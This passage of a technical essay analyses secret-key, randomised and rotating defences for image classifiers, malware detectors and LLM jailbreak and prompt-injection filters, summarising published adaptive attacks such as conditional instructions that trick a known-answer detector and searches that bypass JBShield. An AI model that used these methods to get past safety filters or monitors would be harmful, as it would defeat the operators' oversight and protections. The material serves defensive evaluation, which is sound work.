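| Pixel Shuffling | 91.84% | About 10⁶¹ | 4.45% | 3.70% |
| Bit Flipping | 93.41% | 32 trillion | 3.82% | 77.76% |
| FFX Encryption | 92.30% | 32 trillion, plus a password | 1.70% | 3.27% |

To estimate a key, the attacker starts with a random one and measures the model's accuracy on 128 images transformed with it. They then try swapping each of the 1,128 possible pairs of entries in the key, keeping a swap if it improves accuracy. Ten rounds take about 11,000 tests, whereas trying every key would take 32 trillion.

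The method worked on Bit Flipping because a nearly correct key produces nearly correct images. The attacker can see from each improvement in accuracy that they are getting closer, as with a combination lock that clicks whenever one digit is right. With a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit is as useless as any other wrong key, so the attacker gets no such clues. The number of possible keys is a good guide to security only when nearly correct keys are useless in this way.

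The search requires the model's weights. Without them, an attacker would have to send about 1.4 million images to the live system and would also need a way to submit images transformed with their own guesses.

### Attacking without finding the key

Pixel Shuffling survived the key search but not a different kind of attack. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, made no attempt to find the key. They used the defended classifier's weights and training data to train a substitute for the secret transformation:

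1. Put a new, trainable component in front of the classifier, where the secret transformation would normally go.
2. Keep the classifier's weights fixed and train the new component until the two together label ordinary images correctly.
3. Use gradients to attack this combination, then send the altered images to the real system.

The new component only has to give the classifier something it can recognise, so it doesn't have to scramble images the same way as the key. The team reports that this "bypass" attack invalidated the block-wise shuffling defence, which people had assumed to be robust.

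Rusu and colleagues also proposed a keyed defence. It trains a tiny neural network to reproduce each image and passes that network's internal values to the classifier. A secret 64-bit seed sets the tiny network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the pixels. The defence hindered many attacks, including some adaptive ones, but the bypass worked better against it than the other methods did. The team explicitly did not claim that the classifier was robust.

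In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) accept that well-designed adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier block-wise defence. In their ImageNet comparison, that defence's accuracy fell from 75.69% without an attack to 10.06% against an attacker with a guessed key.

The new version starts with a public image model and retrains only its first and last layers on images shuffled with a secret key. Retraining takes a single pass through the data, so replacing a leaked key is much easier than retraining a whole model. The operator can also combine keys with fresh randomness by preparing five keys, each with its own pair of layers, and picking one at random for every image.

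The attacker knows the method, the training data and the public model's weights, but not the keys or the retrained layers. Hiding those layers gives the defender a substantial extra advantage, because the bypass attack needs the complete trained classifier. Accuracy without an attack falls considerably, from 80.15% to about 72%. The version with one key kept 64.74% accuracy against attacks prepared on the public model and 70.65% against those prepared on a copy with a guessed key.

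The team also let the attacker prepare several keys and average over them, as in EOT. The attacker's success rate against the five-key version rose from 8.46% with one attacker key to 10.93% with three and 14.77% with five. The rate was still rising at five keys, so nobody knows how well an attacker with 50 would do. MaungMaung and colleagues call for more adaptive tests.

The attacker did not have the real key in any of the tests of shuffled images. An attacker with both the key and the weights can apply the shuffle and compute gradients through it, because shuffling only moves values around. The classifiers had no other training to resist attacks, so I expect they would do little better than undefended ones against such an attacker. An operator should test this directly to learn how much protection would remain after a leak.

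### Secret rules for rewriting prompts

Operators can also keep a secret in the text that reaches a language model. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, September 2026) describes a fixed rule that inserts punctuation at chosen points in every user's message. Like SmoothLLM, it relies on small changes disrupting jailbreaks more than ordinary questions, but it makes the same changes every time and needs only one model call. The rule serves as a key if the operator keeps it secret.

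The team found the rule with *genetic programming*, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates from a population. They tested it on 33 open-weight models with 22 kinds of jailbreak, and a judge scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance. The share of answers that scored 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. Answers to harmless questions were almost as good as before, with an average score of 8.35 instead of 8.62, though these were all short questions from Quora.

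Reš and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know about the defence, the second knows that it exists but not which rule it uses, and the third knows the rule and can design attacks around it. Their experiments cover only the first. They claim no robustness against the third, and note that adaptive attacks on SmoothLLM have mostly had success rates above 95%.

The rule also has drawbacks as a secret key. Users may be able to extract it, much as they extract system prompts, by asking the model to repeat their message exactly and looking for punctuation they didn't type. Replacing it also takes a lot of computation, because the search tested 50 candidates on 230 prompts in each of 105 generations, or about 1.2 million model answers. An operator could avoid the search by picking random positions and punctuation, but the study didn't test whether that works as well.

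### Random delimiters and check strings

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in outside material, such as an email that an assistant has to summarise. The model receives the email and the user's request as one piece of text, so it may follow the planted instructions.

A simple countermeasure is to put the email between *random delimiters*, strings that the attacker can't guess, and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. This stops an attacker from faking the end of the email, but the model still reads any instructions inside the delimiters and may follow them. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which delimiters and similar defences had limited effect or made the application less useful.

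*Known-answer detection* uses a random string as a test instead. Before the assistant sees the email, the operator takes these steps:

1. Generate a secret check string, such as seven random letters.
2. Ask a separate detection model to repeat the string and ignore the text that follows.
3. Add the email after that request.
4. Block the email if the string is missing from the model's answer.

The method relies on hidden instructions distracting the detection model from its task. Liu and colleagues strengthened it by training the detection model to be especially easy to distract. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's weights, the wording of the request and everything else except the secret string. In their tests, the detector almost never flagged clean text and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. It also did well against three adaptive attacks, as long as the attacker wanted the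 assistant to do a different task from the user's.

Three months later, *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) broke this defence without using the weights or any automated search. The attacker never sees the check string, but it sits in the same prompt as the attacker's text. The attack uses conditional instructions that make the detection model return the string and make the assistant carry out the malicious task.

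The team tested seven kinds of malicious task, and compared the trained detector with the ordinary Mistral 7B model it came from:

| Detection model | Clean text wrongly blocked | Older attack missed | New attack missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Mistral 7B | 79% to 100% | 0.8% to 8.5% | 4.5% to 11.7% |
| Trained detector | 0% to 1% | 0% | 46.5% to 98.7% |

The ordinary model missed few attacks mainly because it blocked nearly everything. Training fixed that, but it also made the detector more likely to follow the attacker's instructions, which were now to return the right answer. Attacks got past the detector and made the assistant do the malicious task up to 88% of the time.

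Choudhary and colleagues argue that hiding the wording of the detection request wouldn't solve the problem, because an attacker could still write text that affects the two models differently. They didn't test this, but Kanwat's success in 2026 with wrong guesses at Shieldstral's question also suggests that hiding the wording isn't enough.

### Why more keys may not help

A password check accepts only the right password, so doubling the number of possible passwords doubles the attacker's work. Doubling the number of possible keys in a keyed defender doesn't necessarily do the same, because the attacker can succeed without the key by finding an input that gets through, and the same input may get through under many keys.

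Let q(x) be the share of possible keys under which attack x succeeds. If the operator picks a key at random and the attacker knows nothing about it, the attacker's best chance of succeeding on the first attempt is the largest q(x) they can find. This chance doesn't depend directly on the number of keys.

Choudhary and colleagues measured something close to q(x) for check strings. They gave the detection model the same attack text with each of 500 random strings, and it followed the attack and returned the string in 94.8% of cases. There are about 8 billion strings of seven capital letters. With 20 letters there would be about 2 × 10²⁸, but an attack that makes the model copy whatever string is there would probably work just as often. An operator with only 100 keys would be much safer if no attack worked under more than one of them, because the first attempt would then succeed at most 1% of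 the time.

Changing the string for every request doesn't help much either. If an attack works under 94.8% of strings and the operator draws a new one each time, at least one of two attempts succeeds 99.7% of the time. With a fixed string, the attack would always fail if the string were among the other 5.2%, but the attacker could switch to different wording.

An operator can at least stop the answers from leaking the key by combining the key with each message in a cryptographic function, as with users' seeds, and using the output as the defender's random bits. A nearly correct key is then no more useful to an attacker than any other wrong key. But changing a comma in the message produces new random bits, so an attacker who sends ten slightly different versions of a message does as well as one who sends the same message ten times to a defender that uses fresh randomness each time.

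## Changing the defence over time

Attackers can learn about a secret key from the defender's answers, so an operator may want to replace the key before they have learned enough. A *moving-target defence* changes its configuration over time so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. It can change a key, a prompt, the decoding settings or the whole model.

In the earlier example, an attacker needed about ten messages to work out which of 1,000 filters an operator was using. If the operator switches filters once a day, the attacker can identify each new filter and exploit it for the rest of the day. If the operator switches after every five messages, the attacker can only narrow the 1,000 filters to about 31 before having to start again.

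### A service with a replaceable key

Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, modelled this kind of defence for ordinary software. In their model, an operator runs a service with a weakness that the attacker knows about and the operator doesn't. The operator uses a random secret key to transform the service. Legitimate requests still work, but an attack written for the original version becomes harmless. An attacker who learns the key can still write an attack for the transformed version.

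The attacker probes the service to learn about the key, builds an attack from the results and launches it. If the operator replaces the key before the attack finishes, the attacker has to start again.

The best-known example is *address space layout randomisation*, which most modern operating systems use to protect a computer's memory. Many attacks make a program jump to a piece of code that is useful to the attacker, so the attacker needs to know that code's address in memory. Address space layout randomisation moves the program's code and data to random addresses, and the amount by which they move acts as the key.

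Evans and colleagues sort attacks on keyed services into five kinds and consider what regular replacement adds against each:

| Attack | How it works | What replacing the key adds |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses a weakness that the key doesn't affect | Nothing |
| Deputy | Gets the service itself to apply the key to the attack | Nothing |
| Guessing | Tries different keys, or attacks that each work under many keys | At most doubles the average time |
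| Probing | Learns the key from one request and uses it in the next | Stops the attack if the key changes in between |
| Incremental | Learns the key piece by piece over many requests | Can add a great deal |

AI defenders also face circumvention and deputy attacks. The fluent jailbreaks that got past SmoothLLM were in effect circumvention attacks, because they didn't depend on exact characters. Choudhary and colleagues' attack on secret check strings was close to a deputy attack, because it made the detection model copy out whatever string the operator had given it.

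### Guessing the key

PaX, the first version of address randomisation for Linux, used only 16 random bits to position shared code on 32-bit computers, which gives 65,536 possible positions. Shacham and colleagues attacked a web server protected this way by trying one position after another. A wrong guess usually crashed the process that handled it, and a right one made the connection hang. The attack took about 216 seconds on average, at roughly 152 guesses a second.

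With a fixed key, each wrong guess rules out one possibility, so the attacker needs about 32,768 guesses on average. If the operator replaces the key after every guess, wrong guesses rule out nothing and the average rises to 65,536:

| | Fixed key | New key after every guess |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of guesses | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| Average time at 152 guesses a second | 216 seconds | 432 seconds |
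| Chance of success within 1,000 guesses | 1.53% | 1.51% |
| Chance of success within 65,536 guesses | 100% | 63% |

Replacing the key as often as possible gains the operator less than four minutes. It gains almost nothing against an attacker limited to 1,000 guesses, because so few wrong guesses barely narrow the search.

Increasing the number of possible keys helps much more here. *On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014) reports that 64-bit Linux used 28 random bits for the same part of memory. At the same speed, an attacker would take about ten days to guess a fixed key of that length.

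As with secret check strings, more keys don't help if one attack works under many of them. Suppose an attack works under 5% of keys. If the operator draws a new key for each attempt, the attack takes 20 attempts on average to succeed, whether there are 100 keys or 100 billion. With a fixed key, an attacker with 20 different attacks, each working under a separate 5% of the keys, would need 10.5 attempts on average. Changing the key for each attempt therefore again roughly doubles the number of attempts needed.

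Attackers who target a program's memory make one attack work for many addresses by putting a run of instructions that do nothing in front of the harmful code. With 127 of these instructions, a jump to any of about 128 addresses reaches the harmful code, which can cut the number of possibilities to try by a factor of up to 128.

### Learning the key piece by piece

Replacing the key is most useful when the attacker needs many steps to learn it and each step depends on the key staying the same. *Instruction set randomisation*, another defence for ordinary software, encodes a program's instructions with a secret key so that any code an attacker inserts turns into nonsense. A four-byte key has about 4.3 billion possible values, but Sovarel and colleagues found that an attacker can sometimes confirm one byte at a time, and each byte has only 256 values. Finding all four bytes then takes 514 guesses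 on average and at most 1,024.

If the operator replaces the key after every m guesses, the attacker has to find all four bytes within m guesses. For m up to 256, the chance of doing so is C(m, 4)/256⁴, where C(m, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from m. When m is 100, this is about 1 in 1,095, so the attacker needs about 1,095 rounds of 100 guesses. Applying the model to other intervals gives these averages, with the speed borrowed from the attack on memory addresses:

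| Key replaced | Average number of guesses | Time at 152 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 514 | 3 seconds |
| Every 500 guesses | 960 | 6 seconds |
| Every 100 guesses | 110,000 | 12 minutes |
| Every 50 guesses | 930,000 | 1.7 hours |
| Every 25 guesses | 8.5 million | 15.5 hours |
| Every 4 guesses | 17 billion | 3.6 years |

Changing the key about once in the time an attack takes slows the attack by the usual factor of two. Shorter key lifetimes help far more, but Evans and colleagues still call replacement every 50 or 100 guesses ineffective, because an automated attack makes that many guesses so quickly. They also report that a program could change its encoding key every 100 milliseconds and run 14% slower on average. The attacker would then get about 15 guesses per key and need three and a half days to succeed.

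An operator can also replace the key after a suspicious event, such as a crash. A skilled attacker may find a probe that doesn't cause that event, so Evans and colleagues suggest replacing the key on a timer as well.

They also describe an alternative that needs no secret. The operator runs two versions of the service side by side and treats any disagreement as a possible attack. If no attack works on both versions, none gets through. However, every request takes twice the computation. Running filters A and B on every message, as in the earlier example, uses the same idea.

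### Moving the right part at the right time

Hobson and colleagues set three conditions for a moving-target defence, and each can fail separately:

- **Coverage:** everything the attacker could use has to move. Linux often left the main program at a fixed address while it randomised the rest, and the main program alone was enough for an attack.
- **Unpredictability:** there must be too many possible moves to guess.
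- **Timeliness:** the move has to happen after the attacker learns something and before they use it.

Some researchers consider poor timeliness the most serious flaw in existing defences. Changing a defence quickly isn't enough by itself. In a probing attack, software can build the attack from what the probe reveals, so the operator may have only the time a message takes to cross the network and back.

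Rotating between versions of an AI defender helps less when the attacker has copies of them. An attacker with all 1,000 versions of a filter can prepare an attack on each one in advance. Even if each attack takes a week to prepare, they can use the right one as soon as they know which version is running. Rotation therefore helps most when the attacker has to prepare the attack after the change, as they would if the operator trained new versions that nobody outside had seen.

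### Tests on rotating malware detectors

Rashid and Such (2025), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, compared four rotating defences. The detectors classify a program by its features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. Two of the four hardly moved at all in practice:

| Defence | How it is supposed to move | What it did in the tests |
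|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD | Makes 20 variants of a neural network and replaces them when the system is idle | Gave mostly constant answers |
| Morphence | Makes four variants and replaces them after 1,000 queries | Gave constant answers between replacements |
| MTDeep | Uses game theory to choose among five neural networks | Always chose the same network |
| StratDef | Chooses among models of different types for each prediction | Gave varying answers |

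The weaker attacker saw only whether the detector answered "malware" or "benign". The stronger one also had the training data. Neither knew which models the defence contained, or even that it rotated, but the attacks allowed for that possibility. The main one had four steps:

1. Send programs to the detector and record its answers.
2. Train four surrogates of different types on those answers.
3. Alter a piece of malware until it fools at least three of the four.
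4. Send it to the real detector.

The third step matters because malware that fools several different models is more likely to fool whichever one the defence uses. For the weaker attacker, evasion rates reached 96.3% and 96.1% on two collections of Android programs and 42.3% on Windows programs, where the attacker could add features but not remove them. The attack needed few queries, and Rashid and Such report high evasion rates with surrogates trained on 100 or fewer samples.

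The rates count only malware that had already fooled the surrogates, so they don't measure how much malware an attacker could disguise in the first place. The team also altered lists of features instead of working programs. They ruled out changes that would obviously break a program but didn't run the altered malware to check that it still did harm.

StratDef, which Rashid and Such designed themselves, did much better than the other defences on one Android collection, where the surrogate attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. It was weaker against a second attack, which used no surrogates and kept adding features from harmless programs until the malware was no longer detected. When the attacker knew which features were most common in harmless programs, this second attack evaded nearly all the defences. It needed fewer than 80 queries against most of them on the older Android collection.

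The team also sent each successful piece of malware 100 times. It got past DeepMTD, Morphence and MTDeep every time. In the surrogate attack, it got past StratDef 95% of the time on the older Android collection, 65% on the newer one and 53% on Windows. So even StratDef, the defence that really moved, would usually have let the same file through again within one or two tries.

#### Finding out how the defence moves

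An attacker can learn the replacement schedule by sending the same program repeatedly and watching for a different answer. Rashid and Such sent Morphence the same program 10,000 times. The answer changed only at multiples of 1,000, which fits Morphence's actual limit of 1,000 queries between replacements. An attacker who knows the limit can do all the probing and attacking before the next replacement.

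They therefore recommend switching models on a timer or at random, not in response to users' queries, and assuming that settings such as the query limit will leak. They also advise operators to test whether the deployed system really switches, to use different types of model, and to pair rotation with a monitor that detects attacks in progress. The number of models mattered little, since DeepMTD had 20 and was one of the easiest to evade. That fits the theory of random mixtures, in which extra classifiers help only if the same attack doesn't fool them all.

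A simpler defence without rotation blocked a program if any one of several models flagged it. This was often at least as hard to evade as StratDef, but it raised many more false alarms. Morphence also had a relatively high false-alarm rate.

### Rotating parts of a language-model system

*Jailbreaker in Jail* (Chen, Paliwal and Yan, 2023) proposed an early moving-target defence for language models. *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) describes a defence that changes the decoding settings and system prompt each time the model runs. In tests using four attacks on five models, it was more effective than six other defences on three of the models.

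Rotating system prompts isn't always better than keeping one good prompt. In Park and colleagues' tests, changing the system prompt could raise an attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 2% to 58%. Switching evenly between those two prompts would give an average success rate of 30%, so it would be better to keep the prompt with the 2% rate, at least against that attack.

#### Rotating separators

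The most detailed results concern the random delimiters that separate untrusted text from the operator's instructions. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, picked a pair of separators at random from a list for each request. They assumed that an attacker who knows the list can guess the right pair with probability 1/n, where n is its length, and always succeeds after a right guess. After a wrong guess, the attack still works with probability p. The total chance of success is:

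1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p

With 100 separators and a p of 5%, each attempt has a 5.95% chance of success, so an attacker who can keep trying needs about 17 attempts on average. Making the list ten times longer reduces the chance only to about 5.1%, and an endless list would still leave it at 5%. Choosing separators that reduce p to 1% would help more, bringing the chance with 100 separators down to about 2%.

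A genetic search produced 84 separators, and each of 1,200 attacks was sent five times to an assistant that summarised text. The attacks succeeded 1.83% of the time with GPT-3.5, 1.92% with GPT-4, 4.28% with DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17% with Llama 3.3 70B. These results don't isolate the effect of rotation, because the test didn't include a version that used one good separator every time. In a separate test on GPT-3.5 with the same separators, the attack success rate ranged from 21% to 95% depending on how the prompt explained the boundary.

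Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, replaced the list with a newly generated pair for every request, so that a leaked separator would be useless afterwards. They tested several attacks, including one that disguised its instructions with odd spelling and claimed to be urgent:

| Model and attack | Separators from a list | New separators each time |
|---|---|---|
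| Llama 3.3 70B, disguised instructions | 88 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instructions split into parts | 26 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, disguised instructions | 45 of 100 | 38 of 100 |

The improvement on Llama was large, but it probably didn't come from making leaks useless. The attacks were fixed texts that didn't use earlier leaks, and no separator leaked in any run with disguised instructions. The new separators also looked different from the old ones, so Llama may have recognised them more reliably as a boundary. Testing one fixed separator in the new style would settle this. The difference on DeepSeek was small enough to be chance.

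Using a new separator for each request doesn't stop the model from leaking it. When an attack asked the model to repeat its boundary markers, the model did so every time under both methods. Changing the separator still helps against later attacks, because a leaked one is useless in the next request, but not against an attack that can obtain and use the separator within the same request.

#### Altering each copy of a model

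Vörös's *Locking it down* describes LLM salting, a defence developed by the security company Sophos. A *salt* is a random value that a website combines with each password before scrambling and storing it, so that attackers can't use one precomputed table against every site. LLM salting similarly alters a model so that jailbreaks prepared on the original stop working. Sophos tested it on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, and both kept their ordinary abilities.

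Altering the model addresses the problem of many companies running the same public model. Unless the operator keeps making new versions, the alteration is closer to a fixed key than to a rotating one. Someone who obtains the altered model can prepare new jailbreaks on it.

#### Attacks that ignored the defence

The separator tests and the salting test all used attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. Wang and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a language model rewrote prompt injections to get past each of ten defences. Across five models, many of the defences did much worse than they had against fixed attacks, though some that restricted the whole system still gave protection. The attack success rates measured against rotating separators are therefore likely to be lower than an attacker could achieve by looking for wording that works under most separators.

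### What rotation costs

Changing a few characters in a prompt adds almost no delay. Wang and colleagues measured 0.06 milliseconds per request. Dorzhiev and Liu report 2.7 microseconds in one place and figures that imply 2.7 milliseconds in another, but either is tiny beside the half-second or more that a language model typically takes to answer. They also had Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in their attack tests, grade answers to 100 ordinary requests. The answers averaged 5 out of 5 with the new separators and 4.96 without the defence. With scores that close to the maximum, the test could easily have missed a small loss of quality.

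A defence that changes over time takes more runs to test. An operator with 84 separators and five prompt templates has 420 combinations. Sending 1,000 inputs to each one 100 times would take 42 million runs, compared with 100,000 for a single configuration. Picking a combination at random for each run requires fewer runs but can miss a weak one. If an attack always works with one of the 84 separators and never with the others, 100 random runs have a 30% chance of never using that separator, but an attacker who can keep resending the message will get through after 84 attempts on average.

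The operator may also have to repeat the work when the model changes. Wang and colleagues tuned their separators on GPT-3.5, and attacks succeeded more than four times as often on Llama.

Rotating whole models takes more resources, because the operator has to train, store and update each one. Hobson and colleagues point out that having many software variants also makes users' errors hard to reproduce. The operator of an AI defender would need to log which version handled each request and keep the old versions to find out why last month's filter let a message through.

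## Testing the defence and limiting attempts

An operator may protect a filter with fresh randomness, a key and a hidden prompt. If test attacks then fail, the secrets may be working, or the attacks may be weak. Testers can find out which by attacking first with knowledge of every secret, then with one fewer each time.

### Hiding one secret at a time

The test has four stages, which run from level 5 of the attacker's knowledge down to level 2:

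1. Give the testers the weights, the prompt, the key and the random bits of every request, and confirm that their attacks succeed.
2. Hide the random bits.
3. Hide the key as well. Draw a new key for each repetition, because any single key might be unusually good or bad.
4. Hide the prompt as well.

The testers redesign their attacks at every stage. From stage 2 they average over random draws of their own, and from stage 3 over keys of their own too. The fall in success between two stages estimates what the newly hidden secret is worth. The results might look like this:

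| What the testers lack | Requests that succeed on the first attempt | Within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 95% |
| Random bits | 40% | 94% |
| Random bits and key | 25% | 80% |
| Random bits, key and prompt | 23% | 78% |

Here fresh randomness lowers the attacker's success rate by 55 percentage points on the first attempt, but by only one point over ten attempts. Hiding the key lowers it by about 15 points in both cases. Hiding the prompt has almost no effect, but the effect might have been larger if the operator had hidden the prompt before the key, since two secrets can stop the same attacks. It therefore also helps to test each secret alone, with the others revealed.

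In their guide to testing, Carlini and colleagues recommend that testers of any randomised defence first pick one random value, use only that value, and check that attacks succeed. Testers can then bring the randomness back gradually and check that the success rate begins to fall. According to the guide, attacks that fail even with the randomness fixed are probably not working correctly.

Stage 1, with the randomness fixed, is the easiest version of the problem for the testers. The defender gives the same answer to the same input every time, so they can see exactly what each change to an input does. Suppose their attack succeeds on 4% of requests with the randomness fixed and 3% with it hidden. The operator would have little reason to credit the hidden randomness for the low 3% rate, because the attack hardly worked even with the randomness fixed.

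A low figure at stage 1 can also mean that the model is robust without its secrets. Running the same attack on an undefended version of the model, and on a defence that others have already broken, helps to distinguish the two explanations. Testers should also double the number of search steps and see whether more attacks succeed. Carlini and colleagues warn that gradient-free attacks did badly against randomised models in 2019, so a tester who used only such an attack could easily have overestimated how much protection the randomness gave.

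An attack success rate near 100% at stage 1 is also desirable because it makes the drop at stage 2 an upper bound on the protection the random bits provide. A better attack could raise the success rate at stage 2, which would shrink the drop, but there is little room to raise it at stage 1.

### Attacks designed for the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* is the largest test of this kind on language models. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They used gradients, models rewarded during training for successful attacks, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences.

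The search had up to 800 queries for each scenario. These are some of its results on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection against assistants that use tools, beside those of a fixed attack that comes with the test:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks text with delimiters) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
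| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (another filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any of the defences helped. The search did work on that model, and Prompt Guard made no difference to its success rate. PIGuard was the most robust defence on Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. The paper concludes that defences based on prompts, such as Spotlighting, add no robustness. That seems slightly too strong, given that the search's success rate fell from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini, although results varied a lot between runs of the search.

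Tests of MELON also give a rough idea of how much it helps to keep a defence secret. MELON runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions again. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. An operator can't count on that 19-point difference, because MELON's design is public.

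#### JBShield and its replacement

The detector JBShield compares a model's internal activations with two patterns, one typical of harmful content and one typical of jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both match. Its developers reported that adaptive attacks on Llama 3 8B never succeeded. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built new adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the detector.

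An attack that only suppressed the model's tendency to refuse succeeded on 6.1% of prompts, because JBShield caught nearly all the rest. A second attack, which also pushed the harmful-content score below its threshold, succeeded on 53.4%. The jailbreak score stayed high every time, but JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high. The second attack succeeded on 30.7% of prompts against the full system, which also alters the activations of suspicious prompts.

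Derya and Sunar started with 100 harmful requests but calculated the percentages using only those for which the search produced a finished attack. The 53.4% is 47 out of 88. A simpler attack that targeted only the harmful-content score got 50%, which is 47 out of 94. Both attacks therefore succeeded on 47 of the original 100 requests.

Recalibrating JBShield with different numbers of example prompts didn't stop the attack. Rerun against each new version, the attack got past the detector 43.6% to 64.1% of the time. Recalibration changes the detector's reference patterns and thresholds, somewhat like changing a key, but the attacker had full knowledge of each new version. The test didn't measure whether attacks made for earlier versions would still have worked.

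The team then designed a replacement for JBShield that checks the refusal signal at three layers of the network and five positions in the text. The attack that had beaten JBShield failed every time against the replacement. A new attack, built with full knowledge of the replacement, succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps.

That is a good result for a defence with nothing hidden, but a figure this low is also a reason to recheck the attack. The search had a limit of 600 steps and used 514 on average, so many runs must have hit the limit. Doubling the limit would be an easy check. The detector also missed 42% of PAIR's fluent prompts, so an attacker might do better by starting from those. All the tests used one model.

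#### Attackers trained against each model

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. Their main defence, ACT, trains a model to have the same internal activations just before it answers, whether a harmful request is plain or disguised. A comparison method, BCT, instead trains the model to give the same output in both cases.

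Each attacker practised on 15 harmful requests and then tried 85 it had not seen. It had 40 attempts at each request, in eight sessions of five, and could read the target's earlier replies within a session. A request counted as broken if any of the 40 attempts worked:

| Model | ACT, unseen | BCT, unseen | ACT, seen | BCT, seen | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 31% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
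| Phi-4-reasoning | 0% | 6% | 0% | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14% | 31% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30% | 58% | 47% | 53% | 88% |

ACT did well on four of the five models. The paper treats the seen requests as the harder test for a defence because the attacker has practised on them, but ACT on Qwen3-1.7B did worse on the unseen ones. The results on unseen requests are more informative, because with only 15 seen requests, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 20%.

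One result also suggests that the trained attackers were weaker than they could have been. Against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, ordinary fixed jailbreaks succeeded on 51% of requests and the trained attacker on only 36%. An attacker who knew about both would use both, so testers can count the defence as broken on a request if any attack in their collection succeeds.

Prompt injection was harder to stop. On Qwen3-8B, fixed attacks from a standard test worked 2.5% of the time against BCT and 0.7% against ACT. The trained attacker, with eight attempts per example, succeeded on 94.4% of examples against BCT and 59.3% against ACT. The extra attempts explain only a little of this increase, and the rest came from designing the attack for the target. Against BCT, eight independent attempts that each worked 2.5% of the time would have succeeded on at most 18% of examples.

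### Reporting success by number of attempts

Comparisons between attacks, or between defences, can reverse when the number of attempts changes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared two attacks on the open model Vicuna. One repeatedly rewrote the request and could collect up to 25 answers, while the other wrapped the request in a story and collected one. The rewriting attack scored 32 percentage points higher. When both attacks could collect at most five answers, it scored 50 points lower, though the change also reduced its lines of search from five to one.

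The same study tested Llama 2 7B on 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak. A fairly strict judge found no successes when the model gave one answer to each request, but found at least one success for half of the requests when it gave 100 answers to each. Some of those successes may be the judge's mistakes, but a test with a single answer per request would have missed the problem.

An attempt should count only if it could have turned out differently from the last one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this requires the attack to vary, or the target or defence to behave randomly. Sending one message 100 times to a deterministic filter should therefore count as one attempt. As a check, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means that the attempts differed.

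Testers don't need a new experiment for every number of attempts. Suppose they sample 100 varied attempts at a request and four succeed. If they pick ten of the 100 at random, the chance that at least one is a success is:

1 − C(96, 10)/C(100, 10) ≈ 35%

The expected position of the first success is (100 + 1)/(4 + 1), or about the 20th attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports the median of this figure over the requests that succeeded at least once, and Nasr and colleagues also exclude failures from their median number of queries. Such medians need the overall success rate beside them, because a defence that permanently blocks every difficult request but lets the easy ones through quickly would have a very low median.

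For larger numbers of attempts, Feng and colleagues give a formula for extending the curve. If S(n) is the share of requests broken within n attempts, then:

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

The number α comes from the spread of success rates across requests. If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of requests on which no attack has succeeded. For example, if attacks have succeeded on 40% of requests after 100 attempts, they will have succeeded on about 70% after 1,000.

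#### What zero successes prove

If testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be just under 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 failures in a row about 5% of the time. At a rate just under 1%, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Limiting an attacker's attempts makes the defence easier to test as well as harder to beat. To claim that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding, the operator needs a success rate per attempt below about one in 100,000. Supporting that with the same confidence takes roughly 300,000 test attempts without a success. If the attacker gets only five attempts, the rate can be as high as 0.2%, and about 1,500 test attempts without a success are enough.

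If the 300 attempts used 300 different messages, this average may also hide a few that always get through.

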